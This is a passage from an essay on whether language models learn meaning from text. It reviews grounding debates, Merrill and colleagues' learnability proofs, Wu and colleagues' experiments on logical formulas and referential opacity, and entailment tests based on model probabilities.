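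Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a footnote that their answer is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say. They ask whether a model's words are linked to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that link. A model's "Peano" could refer to Peano even if the model has learned nothing that would distinguish him from Gödel.

Externalism makes it doubtful that there is a moment of learning for researchers to find in the weights. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people on both planets might write exactly the same sentences about "water", though theirs are about XYZ and ours are about H₂O. If a model were trained on each planet's text, in the same order and from the same starting weights, the two models could come out identical. If externalism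 is right, they would still refer to different substances. Researchers could not detect the difference by probing or testing the weights, or by searching the two corpora, which contain the same strings, so they would have to know where the text came from.

Checkpoints and the order of the data would still reveal a little. An untrained model that produced "Peano" by chance would be in the same position as the ants. It could start to use the name as people do only after training on text that contained it. Pythia's data order is public, so a researcher could find the first batch that contained the name, which would set the earliest possible date. On this account, there is no reason to pick any particular checkpoint after that, except perhaps the one at which the model has become enough like a speaker to join the community, and nobody has said how to measure that.

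### Grounding a model's internal states

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the numbers inside a model. They distinguish five links that researchers call grounding, which connect a representation to the thing it stands for, to the senses and movement, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, or to a store of knowledge. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem, because the others connect representations with each other. A model that links "dog" to a picture of a dog still needs something to make the picture about dogs. They therefore think that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

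The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. The paper treats the first condition as fairly easy to meet. People who deal with the world write the text, so the text carries information about it, and most humans also know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them.

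To show that language models can meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training after the text-prediction stage. People rank several answers to the same question by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Developers train another model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers predicted to rank highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to keep track of the board because that improves its predictions.

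The weak point is the people who rank the answers, because they reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. If most of them share a mistake, training favours the mistaken answer, and the states it selects carry information about the raters' beliefs. This usually makes no difference. A researcher with the rankings could look for questions the raters got wrong and check whether the model gives their answer or the correct one.

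Readers of the blog post raised other objections. One compared a model to a thermometer, which correlates with temperature but understands nothing. This doesn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière, who say explicitly that a system can have states with content without understanding language. Wojciech Kryszak's comment is harder to answer. Engineers also tune simple control devices, such as oven thermostats, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Either those states are about temperature in the same sense, which makes grounding a much smaller achievement, or the two conditions leave something out.

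The dispute continues in two other papers from 2026. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that only referential grounding is relevant but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on relations between words. It argues that if models have grounding at all, this is because people's practice of referring to things has left traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Researchers could investigate this fairly directly by looking for the traces in the corpus and the relations in the checkpoints, then testing whether removing the traces prevents the relations from forming.

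To examine Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument, researchers would need to look at the training that follows text prediction. Pythia has no checkpoints from this later training, but OLMo 3 does. Even then, the weights may not show a change, because a state that already tracked some fact could survive the later training unaltered and gain its function simply by surviving. The training history would then be part of what makes the state meaningful, as well as evidence about how it arose.

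### What evidence could settle

The table shows what each account implies for someone who has a model's checkpoints and its training data.

| Account | What would count as learning meaning | What checkpoints could show | What the corpus could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (Bender and Koller) | getting from an expression to something outside language, such as a speaker's intent or a program's output | when a model starts to predict the output of new programs | whether the training data were only form, or included unit tests and similar clues |
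| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | gradually acquiring the right relations between concepts | a curve for each concept, with no natural starting point | where the relations came from, but not whether the model has them |
| History of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | perhaps nothing: the words refer because of their history, if the model belongs to a speech community | little, apart from when the model begins to use a word in ordinary ways | when the model first met a word and, if the sources are known, who used it |
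| Grounded states (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | training selects an internal state because it carries information about the world | when such a state appears and whether it affects the model's answers | what the training rewarded, including the rankings used in later stages |

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a model can execute new programs after reading code without unit tests, and whether its internal states mirror the relations between colours. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should settle the grounding question by studying models' representations rather than relying on thought experiments alone. In a 2020 essay that Mandelkern and Linzen cite, the linguist Christopher Potts saw no compelling reason to rule out that future models would come to understand language. He seems right about models' abilities,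 given how quickly the coconut catapult example stopped being difficult for them.

Other disagreements are about what counts as meaning, and no experiment would settle them. Bender and Koller accept that a model can learn from form alone which words are similar, and perhaps even something like the semantic structure of sentences. They call this a reflection of meaning, while Piantadosi and Hill call much the same thing an important part of meaning. The two sides could agree about every internal state of a model and still disagree about this. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) attributes part of the dispute to careless use of "meaning" and "understanding".

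Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reclassified in this way, no result on translation can count against their conclusion, and a factual question has turned into one about definitions.

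Bender and Koller said in advance that a system that has learned the meaning of Java knows how to execute Java code, so it is harder for them to dismiss a model's success there. Piantadosi and Hill should accept the same test, since executing a program means combining its symbols in the right way. Coelho Mollo and Millière should also accept it, at least for logical symbols such as AND and OR, if relations between symbols are enough there. Formal languages are therefore the best place to test how much a model can learn from text, because people who disagree about the meaning of "coconut" can still agree on what "(T ∧ F)" stands for.

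## The case that text can teach meaning when expressions have fixed values

A learner that gets only strings such as "2+6=8" never sees eight objects, but it might still work out which sums have the same value. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, by William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, proves that this is possible for every strongly transparent language, one whose expressions keep the same value in all contexts. Merrill and Smith then worked with Wu and others to test whether language models do this in practice.

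### Learning from questions about equality

Merrill and colleagues give their learner something better than a corpus. It can choose any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the two have the same value there. They call the source of the answers an assertion oracle, and define it for a language L as

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid κ) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } ⟦e \mid κ⟧_L = ⟦e' \mid κ⟧_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

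The learner finds out from the oracle whether two values are equal, but never what they are. Merrill and colleagues think a corpus offers something similar, because people mostly assert what they take to be true. A programmer who has written `x = 3` is far more likely to add `assert x == 3` than `assert x == 4`. No real corpus contains the answer to every question a learner might have, so the oracle sets an upper limit on what a learner could get from assertions.

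Emulation divides the work between two programs. The first, μ, can question the oracle and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value there, without asking anything further. A class of languages is emulatable if a single pair of programs gets this right for every language L in the class, every context κ and every two expressions that are valid in κ:

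$$⟦e \mid κ⟧_L = ⟦e' \mid κ⟧_L \iff δ(μ_L(e), μ_L(e') \mid κ)$$

For a language model, the internal states correspond to the output of μ, and a probe that compares two expressions corresponds to δ.

The proof for strongly transparent languages describes a μ that always works. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, with shorter strings first. Given an expression, it goes down the list and asks the oracle whether each string has the same value as the expression when both stand alone. At the first "yes" it stops and returns that string's position. It always stops, because the list includes the expression itself. In a language of sums, "2+6" and "5+3" both get the position of "8", while "7+5" gets the position of "12".

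Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value standing alone. In a strongly transparent language, expressions with the same standalone value also have the same value in every context where they are valid, so δ only has to check whether the two numbers are equal.

Merrill and colleagues extend the proof to other relations, such as entailment, though the representations then grow exponentially with the length of the expression. The proof establishes that assertions contain enough information, but we can conclude little from it about language models, which learn differently. The learner in the proof chooses its own questions and may need an enormous number of them for a long expression, whereas a language model learns only from the assertions in its corpus.

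### Programs that depend on a hidden number

Merrill and colleagues also construct a class of languages that no learner can emulate, however many questions it asks. The strings are short Python programs like this one:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

In the other kind of program, the last line is `print(True)`. Here n stands for an ordinary number, such as 7, that varies between programs. M has one fixed value throughout a language, but that value is not given in any program. Each language in the class has its own value of M, and in one of them M is infinite.

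The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that δ can tell, for any n, whether they have the same value. Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, n = 50 and n = 1,000, and the answer is "yes" each time. It would get the same answers whether M were infinite or 1,001, so its representations would be the same in both languages. Now δ has to decide the case n = 1,001, where `leq()` equals `True` if M is infinite but not if M is 1,001. δ has the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them. If the learner asks about larger numbers, the same problem arises at a larger n.

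The proof is sound, but the claim it proves is rather narrow. The learner must finish asking questions before it knows which n it will face, although a single question afterwards would be enough. The definition also allows no errors, so a learner that was right for every n up to a billion would still fail. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

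The result also concerns the class as a whole. Each language in it can be emulated on its own, because that language's value of M can be built into μ and δ, even though the value of `leq()` changes with context. Strong transparency is therefore sufficient for emulation but not necessary. Wu and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a learner could master a finite language by going through every case, even though its expressions change value with context.

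Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expect it to be harder than code. A result in their appendix, about text by many authors with different beliefs, may matter more for real corpora than the hidden number does. In this setting, two sentences count as equal if at least one author would treat them as equal. Suppose Ann and Bob both think the shop is closed, but Ann thinks the bridge is closed and Bob thinks it is open. Ann would give "the shop is open" and "the bridge is open" the same value, so the oracle answers "yes", even though Bob would give them different values. A "yes" therefore no longer establishes that two sentences have the same value. A language model has one advantage over this learner, because it can also learn how common each opinion is.

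### Training models on logical formulas

Wu and colleagues built a strongly transparent language out of T (true), F (false), brackets and the signs for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Their training text consists of pairs of formulas with the same truth value, joined by an equals sign. One of the examples in Wu and colleagues' slides is

`(F∧(F∧(¬((¬(T∨T))∧(¬T)))))=(¬(¬(((¬T)∨F)∨(F∨(¬(¬F))))))`

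Both sides are false. T and F never appear alone on either side, so no line of the training text directly gives a formula's value.

They trained two models from scratch on this text. One has the design of GPT-2-small and 86.8 million weights. It is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. The other has the design of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model, and 87.0 million weights. It is a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Each model trained on 819.2 million sequences. Formulas average about 49 tokens, so this comes to roughly 80 billion tokens, more than a quarter of what Pythia was trained on, even though the language has only eight symbols.

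A probe then classified pairs of new formulas as equivalent or not. The simple version of the probe received one list of numbers per formula, either the autoregressive model's internal state at the last token or the masked model's average state over all tokens. It was right 98.8% of the time with the autoregressive model but only 49.9% with an untrained copy of that model, so the probe had not learned logic by itself, which is a general worry about probes.

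With the masked model, the simple probe scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. A second version, which could learn which tokens to weight most heavily, scored 100.0% with the autoregressive model and 63.8% with the masked one. Adding layers to the probe raised the masked model's score to 83.4%, while the untrained copy stayed at chance.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models without a probe. They gave each model a formula followed by an equals sign and one of five short endings with a gap, such as (T ∧ _) or (¬ _), and checked whether T or F had the higher probability in the gap. If the formula is false, the right answer is F in the first ending and T in the second. The autoregressive model averaged 97.0% over the five endings, and the masked model 95.4%.

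So the masked model could evaluate new formulas, even though the simple probe found nothing in it. Several of the paper's other negative results depend on the same kind of probe, so this affects how to interpret them.

The positive results are a good reply to one of Bender and Koller's predictions. They had reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no pure language model could. Wu and colleagues' models had only strings to learn from, and nobody gave them a special mechanism for recognising assertions. They still learned to evaluate formulas they had never seen. (An earlier experiment with formal languages, by Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick, had been less encouraging. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models did not represent individual symbols well, even when the training text contained the relevant signals.)

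The models could not have learned from the training text that T stands for truth, because the text doesn't determine it. Suppose someone read T as false, F as true, ∧ as "or" and ∨ as "and". Every formula would then have the opposite value, but any two formulas that were equal before would still be equal, so every line of the text would still be correct. The models would pass the same tests with the same answers. The models did learn how the symbols relate to each other, which Piantadosi and Hill would count as part of meaning and Bender and Koller would not.

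### What the training text had to contain

The finding most relevant to training data came from varying the text. Wu and colleagues first trained the autoregressive model on lines made from independently sampled pairs of equivalent formulas, and the simple probe scored at chance. They then tried adding lines that set each formula equal to itself (a=a and b=b) and lines that reversed each pair (b=a).

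| Lines in the training text | Simple probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| a=b | 50.5% |
| a=b, b=a | 50.3% |
| a=b, a=a, b=b | 92.7% |
| a=b, b=a, a=a, b=b | 98.8% |

Reversed pairs alone made no difference. Lines such as a=a raised the accuracy, and reversed pairs then added another six points. This is surprising, because a=a is true whatever a means and so seems to be the least informative thing one could write.

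Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra lines make it easier to learn what "=" means. The original lines may also teach little because a formula has only two possible values. Knowing the value of the left side can therefore lower the surprisal of the entire right side, some 49 tokens, by at most 0.69 on average. A model that ignores the values and learns only what formulas look like predicts almost as well. In a line such as a=a, the model can predict the whole right side from the left, so learning to connect the two improves its predictions much more. This would explain why the model starts to use the equals sign, but not why it goes on to work out truth values, and the experiment doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

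The paper reports only the simple probe's accuracy for these four training sets. That probe scored at chance on the masked model, while direct evaluation gave 95.4%, so the model trained without a=a may have learned some logic that the probe missed. Testing it with the five endings would be an easy way to check.

Even so, this is unusually clear evidence that the details of a corpus matter. The model's design was the same in all four cases, and every training set contained only true equations. Describing each set as "true equations between logical formulas" would be accurate but would omit the details behind the difference between 50.5% and 98.8%.

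### When the value depends on the context

To see how much strong transparency matters, Wu and colleagues kept the formulas but changed their meaning. In the altered language, each "(¬T)" also changes every T to F in the expression joined to it by "and" or "or". Each "(¬F)" likewise changes every F there to T. A second "(¬T)" does not change anything back.

Their example is (((¬T) ∨ F) ∨ (¬T)), or "((not true) or false) or (not true)". Under the ordinary rules, it is false:

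1. Both occurrences of (¬T) are false.
2. The left part, ((¬T) ∨ F), is "false or false", which is false.
3. The whole formula is "false or false", which is also false.

Under the altered rules, it is true:

1. The (¬T) on the right is joined to the left part, ((¬T) ∨ F), so the T in that part now means F.
2. The (¬T) in the left part is now "not false", which is true. It is joined only to an F, so it has no side effect of its own.
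3. The left part is "true or false", which is true.
4. Nothing changes the T on the right, so the (¬T) there is still false.
5. The whole formula is "true or false", which is true.

The string "(¬T)" occurs twice in this formula, and is true in one place and false in the other. In a strongly transparent language, it would have the same value in both places.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training and the tests. Untrained models scored about 50% throughout.

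| Test | Autoregressive, ordinary rules | Autoregressive, altered rules | Masked, ordinary rules | Masked, altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Probe that weights tokens | 100.0% | 82.5% | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Direct evaluation | 97.0% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The masked model failed completely. The autoregressive model did worse than before but far better than chance, and two of its scores are averages pulled down by a single low result. The 82.5% covers five runs of the probe, one of which got stuck at around 50%, so the other four must have averaged about 90%. The 91.1% covers the five endings, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. Since no score can exceed 100%, a spread that large is possible only if the model was almost perfect with four of the endings and scored about 55% with the fifth. The autoregressive model had apparently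 learned the altered rules quite well but had trouble with one way of asking about them.

It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from the loss of strong transparency. The altered language takes more work to evaluate, because one has to find every "(¬T)" and "(¬F)" and determine what it affects before calculating anything. Wu and colleagues tried to limit the extra work by choosing a rule that follows the bracket structure, which the model already had to track. But they tested only whole formulas standing alone, which have fixed values under either set of rules, and only the values of their parts shift. A better comparison would include a strongly transparent language that takes just as many steps to evaluate. If accuracy fell there too, the amount of calculation would be the source of the difficulty.

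The decline is also not an instance of the impossibility that Merrill and colleagues proved. Their result is about a learner that doesn't know which of infinitely many languages it faces. The altered language is a single language with computable values, so it is emulatable by their definition. The experiment measures how well two particular models learned that language from one training set.

### Superman and Clark Kent

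Wu and colleagues then turned to English, which clearly isn't strongly transparent, since "today" and "his" refer to different things on different occasions. They chose a subtler case that language model researchers had given little attention.

A context is referentially opaque if replacing an expression with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. *Frege's Problem*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the idea with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. Superman is Clark Kent, but it seems wrong to conclude that she believes that Clark Kent can fly, because she doesn't know they are the same person. Verbs that describe someone's attitude, such as "believes", "wants" and "hopes", create such contexts. Replacing a true clause after one of these verbs with another true clause can also change whether the sentence is true. LibreTexts'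 *Propositional attitudes* gives the example of Copernicus, who believed that the earth revolves around the sun but not that the planets' orbits are ellipses, although both are true.

Wu and colleagues prove that a language with such contexts can't be strongly transparent. They assume that the language is compositional, which means that some function f gives the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts in their places. Let l be the words to the left of a name and r the words to the right, such as "Lois Lane believes" and "is a hero". Let e₁ and e₂ be two expressions with the same denotation when they stand alone, such as "Superman" and "Clark Kent". Suppose the language were strongly transparent. Then l and r would contribute the same thing whichever name stood between them, and

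$$\begin{aligned}
⟦l\,e_1\,r⟧ &= f(⟦l⟧, ⟦e_1 \mid l, r⟧, ⟦r⟧) && \text{by compositionality} \\
&= f(⟦l⟧, ⟦e_1 \mid λ^2⟧, ⟦r⟧) && \text{by strong transparency} \\
&= f(⟦l⟧, ⟦e_2 \mid λ^2⟧, ⟦r⟧) && \text{since } e_1 \text{ and } e_2 \text{ have the same denotation alone} \\
&= f(⟦l⟧, ⟦e_2 \mid l, r⟧, ⟦r⟧) && \text{by strong transparency} \\
&= ⟦l\,e_2\,r⟧ && \text{by compositionality}
\end{aligned}$$

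The two sentences would have to mean the same. In a referentially opaque context they don't, so the language isn't strongly transparent.

The proof depends on treating the two names as having the same denotation when they stand alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead say "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differ in meaning from the start, which would remove the problem. They follow a standard textbook view that a name normally stands for its bearer but takes on a more fine-grained meaning after verbs like "believes". According to LibreTexts, the philosopher Gottlob Frege proposed a shift of this kind.

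### Testing GPT-2 and BERT

Wu and colleagues tested models on this with pairs of sentences that differ only in how they refer to something. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. They used only facts that the model being tested could complete correctly, such as the official language of Laos.

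They trained a simple probe on the internal states of GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and BERT-large, a masked model with 340 million. The probe scored 100% with both models on short sentences like these, but this means little, since it only had to detect whether the verb was one like "wants". So they joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in one of them. Every sentence then contained both kinds of verb, and the probe had to determine which one governed the change. Accuracy fell to 50.4% with GPT-2-XL and 51.0% with BERT-large.

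With both models, the probe tended to classify sentence pairs as equivalent. With GPT-2-XL, it correctly classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 15.5% of the non-equivalent pairs. Comparing the models' internal states without a probe also showed no sign that they treated equivalent pairs as closer in meaning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent referential opacity. That could explain the result, but the probe is weak evidence for it. The probe again received only one list of numbers per sentence, and it had to identify from two such lists which clause had changed and what its verb was. A similar probe had failed to detect the masked model's knowledge of logic, and here there was no direct evaluation to compare the probe with.

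The labels are also debatable. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can mean that she wants to meet a certain man, who happens to be the first person in space. On that reading it is equivalent to the sentence about Gagarin, and Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would often judge such pairs equivalent. The verb is also an imperfect guide to when a substitution is safe. Jennifer Saul observed in 1997 that people also resist swapping "Clark Kent" and "Superman" in simple sentences about going into a phone booth, where nobody's beliefs come up (Wieckowski 2008, *Substitution Puzzles and Substitutional Semantics*). Wu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by pairing a name with a description instead of another name.

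They also continued to train the models themselves on labelled pairs. The probe still scored at chance with up to 10,000 examples, but it came close to 100% with enough examples beyond that. The models may have found a shortcut that the joined clauses didn't rule out. If they didn't, models of this design can learn the distinction but had lacked the right training.

### Evidence from later models

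BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. No one appears to have published a repeat of this probe on a newer model. Later studies of related abilities have had mixed results.

Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, studied the ambiguity in the Gagarin example with a version of RoBERTa. They used texts such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her", and measured whether the model took the pronoun to refer to Mary or to the dentist. If Mary only believes that some dentist is singing, there may be no dentist to meet, so the model should lean towards Mary. That shouldn't apply to "Mary sees a dentist singing", or to any sentence with "that dentist", which picks out a real person. The model did lean more towards Mary after "believes" than after "sees", and more with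 "a" than with "that". But the verb made about as much difference with "that dentist" as with "a dentist", when it should have made hardly any difference with "that dentist". RoBERTa seems to have learned how the verb and the determiner each tend to affect the pronoun's reference, but not how they combine.

Chat models made similar mistakes. "Bob thinks that Ann sold the car" doesn't imply that Ann sold anything. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports that putting a statement under a verb like "thinks" made GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT more likely to accept what followed from the statement, when it should have made them less likely. GPT-4 did become less likely to accept these inferences, but it still accepted many of them.

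*Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) gives an example that is closer to referential opacity. A chat model agreed to swap "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about what John thinks, producing "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid." *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) adds more examples and claims that neural networks, by design, cannot handle such contexts. A few chosen prompts can't support such a general claim, and the extra training that took GPT-2 and BERT close to 100% is some evidence against it.

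Evidence also suggests that newer models track what someone believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who gave two models with 7 billion weights stories about characters with false beliefs. Simple probes could read both what the character believed and what was actually true from the models' internal states. A model needs something like this to handle Lois Lane, who has one set of beliefs about a man the reader knows under two names.

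A model that has the information may not use it well. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* (2025) summarises a study of 24 models with 13,000 questions. The most recent models could tell true statements from false ones more than 90% of the time, but had difficulty when a sentence began with "I believe that" and the belief was false. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models answer differently when a story uses "thinks" to state a character's belief than when the character's actions only imply it. The paper suggests that the word may lead a model to treat the belief as mistaken. People show a similar tendency, so this alone does not show that models fail to understand the verb.

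None of these studies measures how often a recent model makes the Superman mistake. Asking about Superman would be a poor test, because the example is in so many textbooks. A researcher could invent a character with two names, describe who knows what, and ask which statements about people's beliefs are true. With an open model, the researcher could also ask each checkpoint the same questions and count how many explanations of the puzzle appeared in the training data before the first correct answers.

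### Equations in ordinary text

Wu and colleagues offer their own explanation for why the models did better on the altered logic than on English. Besides the possibility that English is harder, they point out that their formulas came with lines such as a=a and b=a, which ordinary text isn't guaranteed to include. A corpus that contains "Corgis are the cutest dogs" may well not contain "The cutest dogs are corgis", and will hardly ever contain "Corgis are corgis". People also write things that are false or are matters of taste.

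They suggest training on text that states such relations more explicitly, for instance with paraphrases. They did not test how much of this text a model needs. Every pair of formulas in their experiment came with the extra lines, so they leave open whether it would be enough for 1% of the training text to be like this. This would be inexpensive to test on the logical language. For English, researchers could start by searching an open corpus for definitions, restatements and translations, which, somewhat like equations, indicate that two expressions have the same meaning.

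Sentences that explicitly equate two things probably make up a small share of ordinary text. Writers rarely state what their readers can already infer, and "Corgis are corgis" is an extreme example of such a statement. If models learn meaning from ordinary text, most of the evidence must come from other kinds of sentences.

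## Whether ordinary text carries information about entailment

Writers tend to leave out what readers can already infer, and this may affect which sentences follow one another in text. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I have a cat", which adds nothing, or with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it. "One is orange" is a more natural next sentence. A model that learns which sentences tend to follow others may therefore learn something about entailment.

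*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) turned this idea into a formula that needs only the probabilities of texts. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on real language models. It detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

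### From redundancy to a formula

A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. Here, the denotation of a sentence x, written ⟦x⟧, is the set of situations in which x is true, so x entails y exactly when ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧.

Merrill and colleagues start with a simple model of a writer, who picks at random from all the sentences they believe. If x entails y, anyone who writes x also believes y, and is as likely to write y next as to repeat x. If x doesn't entail y, some people who write x don't believe y and never write it, so y follows x less often than x follows itself. This signal comes only from people saying what they think is true.

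Real writers also try to be informative and brief. The second model, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, therefore has a writer with beliefs w, who has already written x, choose the next sentence y with a probability that depends on two things:

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y))$$

I is the amount y tells a reader who has already read x, and c is the cost of writing y, such as its length. The positive number α sets how much weight the writer gives to being informative. For texts by such writers, the test is

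$$E(x,y) = \log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} - \log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The dollar sign marks the end of a text. So p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and p(x$) is the probability that it consists of x alone. If x entails y, the score is zero, for the following reasons:

1. A corpus mixes writers with different beliefs, so p(xy) is an average over w. The cost of y is the same for all of them and can go in front: $p(xy) = e^{-c(y)}\, \mathbb{E}_w[g(x,w)\, e^{\alpha I(y \mid x; w)}]$. Here g stands for everything that depends only on x and w.
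2. If x entails y, then y tells the reader nothing new. I is zero, the last factor is 1, and $p(xy) = e^{-c(y)}\, \mathbb{E}_w[g(x,w)]$.
3. Ending the text tells the reader nothing new either, so $p(x\$) = e^{-c(\$)}\, \mathbb{E}_w[g(x,w)]$.
4. Dividing one by the other removes the average and leaves $p(xy)/p(x\$) = e^{c(\$)-c(y)}$, which no longer depends on x.
5. Since y entails itself, p(yy)/p(y$) has the same value, and the difference between the logarithms is zero.

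The repeated sentence corrects for the effort of writing a sentence. A long sentence y may be rare after x just because it is long, and p(yy) indicates how often people write y when it adds nothing.

If x doesn't entail y, the average in step 1 doesn't cancel. Writers who believe y raise the score because they have something new to say, while those who think y is false lower it. Under the theory, the score should be positive on the whole. The 2022 paper originally claimed that the score is zero only when x entails y. Merrill and colleagues describe a later erratum, which added that it can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x, because the two effects can then balance.

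The counts below are invented, and are per million texts. The first sentence, x, is always "I have two cats".

| Next sentence, y | x, then y | x alone | y, then y | y alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat" | 2 | 200 | 5 | 500 | log(0.01) − log(0.01) = 0 |
| "I have a dog" | 40 | 200 | 4 | 400 | log(0.20) − log(0.01) ≈ 3.0 |

The test counts "I have a cat" as entailed by x because the sentence is as rare after x as it is after itself. "I have a dog" is 20 times more common after x than after itself, so it must add information to x.

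### How much text the test needs

Anyone with an open corpus could in principle get these numbers by counting, but most sentences are too rare for the counts to be useful. Merrill and colleagues estimate that useful counts for four-word sentences would require about 10 billion training sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times GPT-3's training text.

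A language model avoids this problem by giving a probability to any text, including text that nobody has written. The 2022 paper tested whether such estimates are good enough, using an artificial language with three possible situations and a handful of utterances, each true in a different combination of those situations. A simulated writer of the second kind produced up to 10 million texts. A trigram model, which predicts each item from the two before it, separated entailed pairs from others better than raw counts did, though not perfectly.

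The same paper expressed doubt about neural models trained on real text, because the formula depends on p(yy) and people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. A model can get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average surprisal, so training does little to correct the error.

### The test on neural models

Merrill and colleagues ran the test on 12 models, from GPT-2 with 117 million weights to Llama 2 with 70 billion. Some had additional chat training. They mainly used four general collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459).

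The test gives each pair a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and any cut-off for entailment would be arbitrary, so the study reports ROC-AUC instead of accuracy. ROC-AUC is the percentage of cases in which the test correctly ranks a randomly chosen entailed pair against a randomly chosen non-entailed pair, and guessing gives 50.

The reversed test, which treats a higher score as a sign of entailment, did better than chance on all four collections. It also beat a simple rule based on sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary text better generally did better on the test. This makes it less likely that the reversal is a fault of weak models, although the newest models tested date from 2023.

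Part of the reversal could come from contradictions, which are included in the non-entailed pairs and which the original theory also expects to score very low. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses without the contradictions. In the remaining pairs, contrary to the theory, entailed sentences scored higher than ones that were merely compatible with the first sentence.

They also wrote smaller sets of pairs for particular constructions, and here the direction varied.

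| Construction | First sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and", "or" | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | original |
| numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | mostly original |
| "all", "some" | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | reversed |
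| passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | reversed |
| optional objects | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | reversed |

The original theory seems right about "or", since it is hard to imagine anyone writing "I saw James. I saw James or Olivia." The passives are useful for another reason. Both candidate sentences share exactly one name with the first sentence, so a model can't distinguish them by counting shared words.

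As another check on the reversal, the study trained a small classifier whose only inputs were the four log probabilities in the formula. On the general collections, its weights mostly had the same signs as the reversed test. It relied less on the two terms about y alone, perhaps because models tend to copy from the preceding text and so overestimate p(yy).

In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the reversed test's scores on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI all rose sharply after around 1 billion training tokens. Merrill and colleagues suggest that features useful for entailment in general may form at this point. The nearest public checkpoints are at about 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, so they can't show how sudden the change was.

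### How often people repeat themselves

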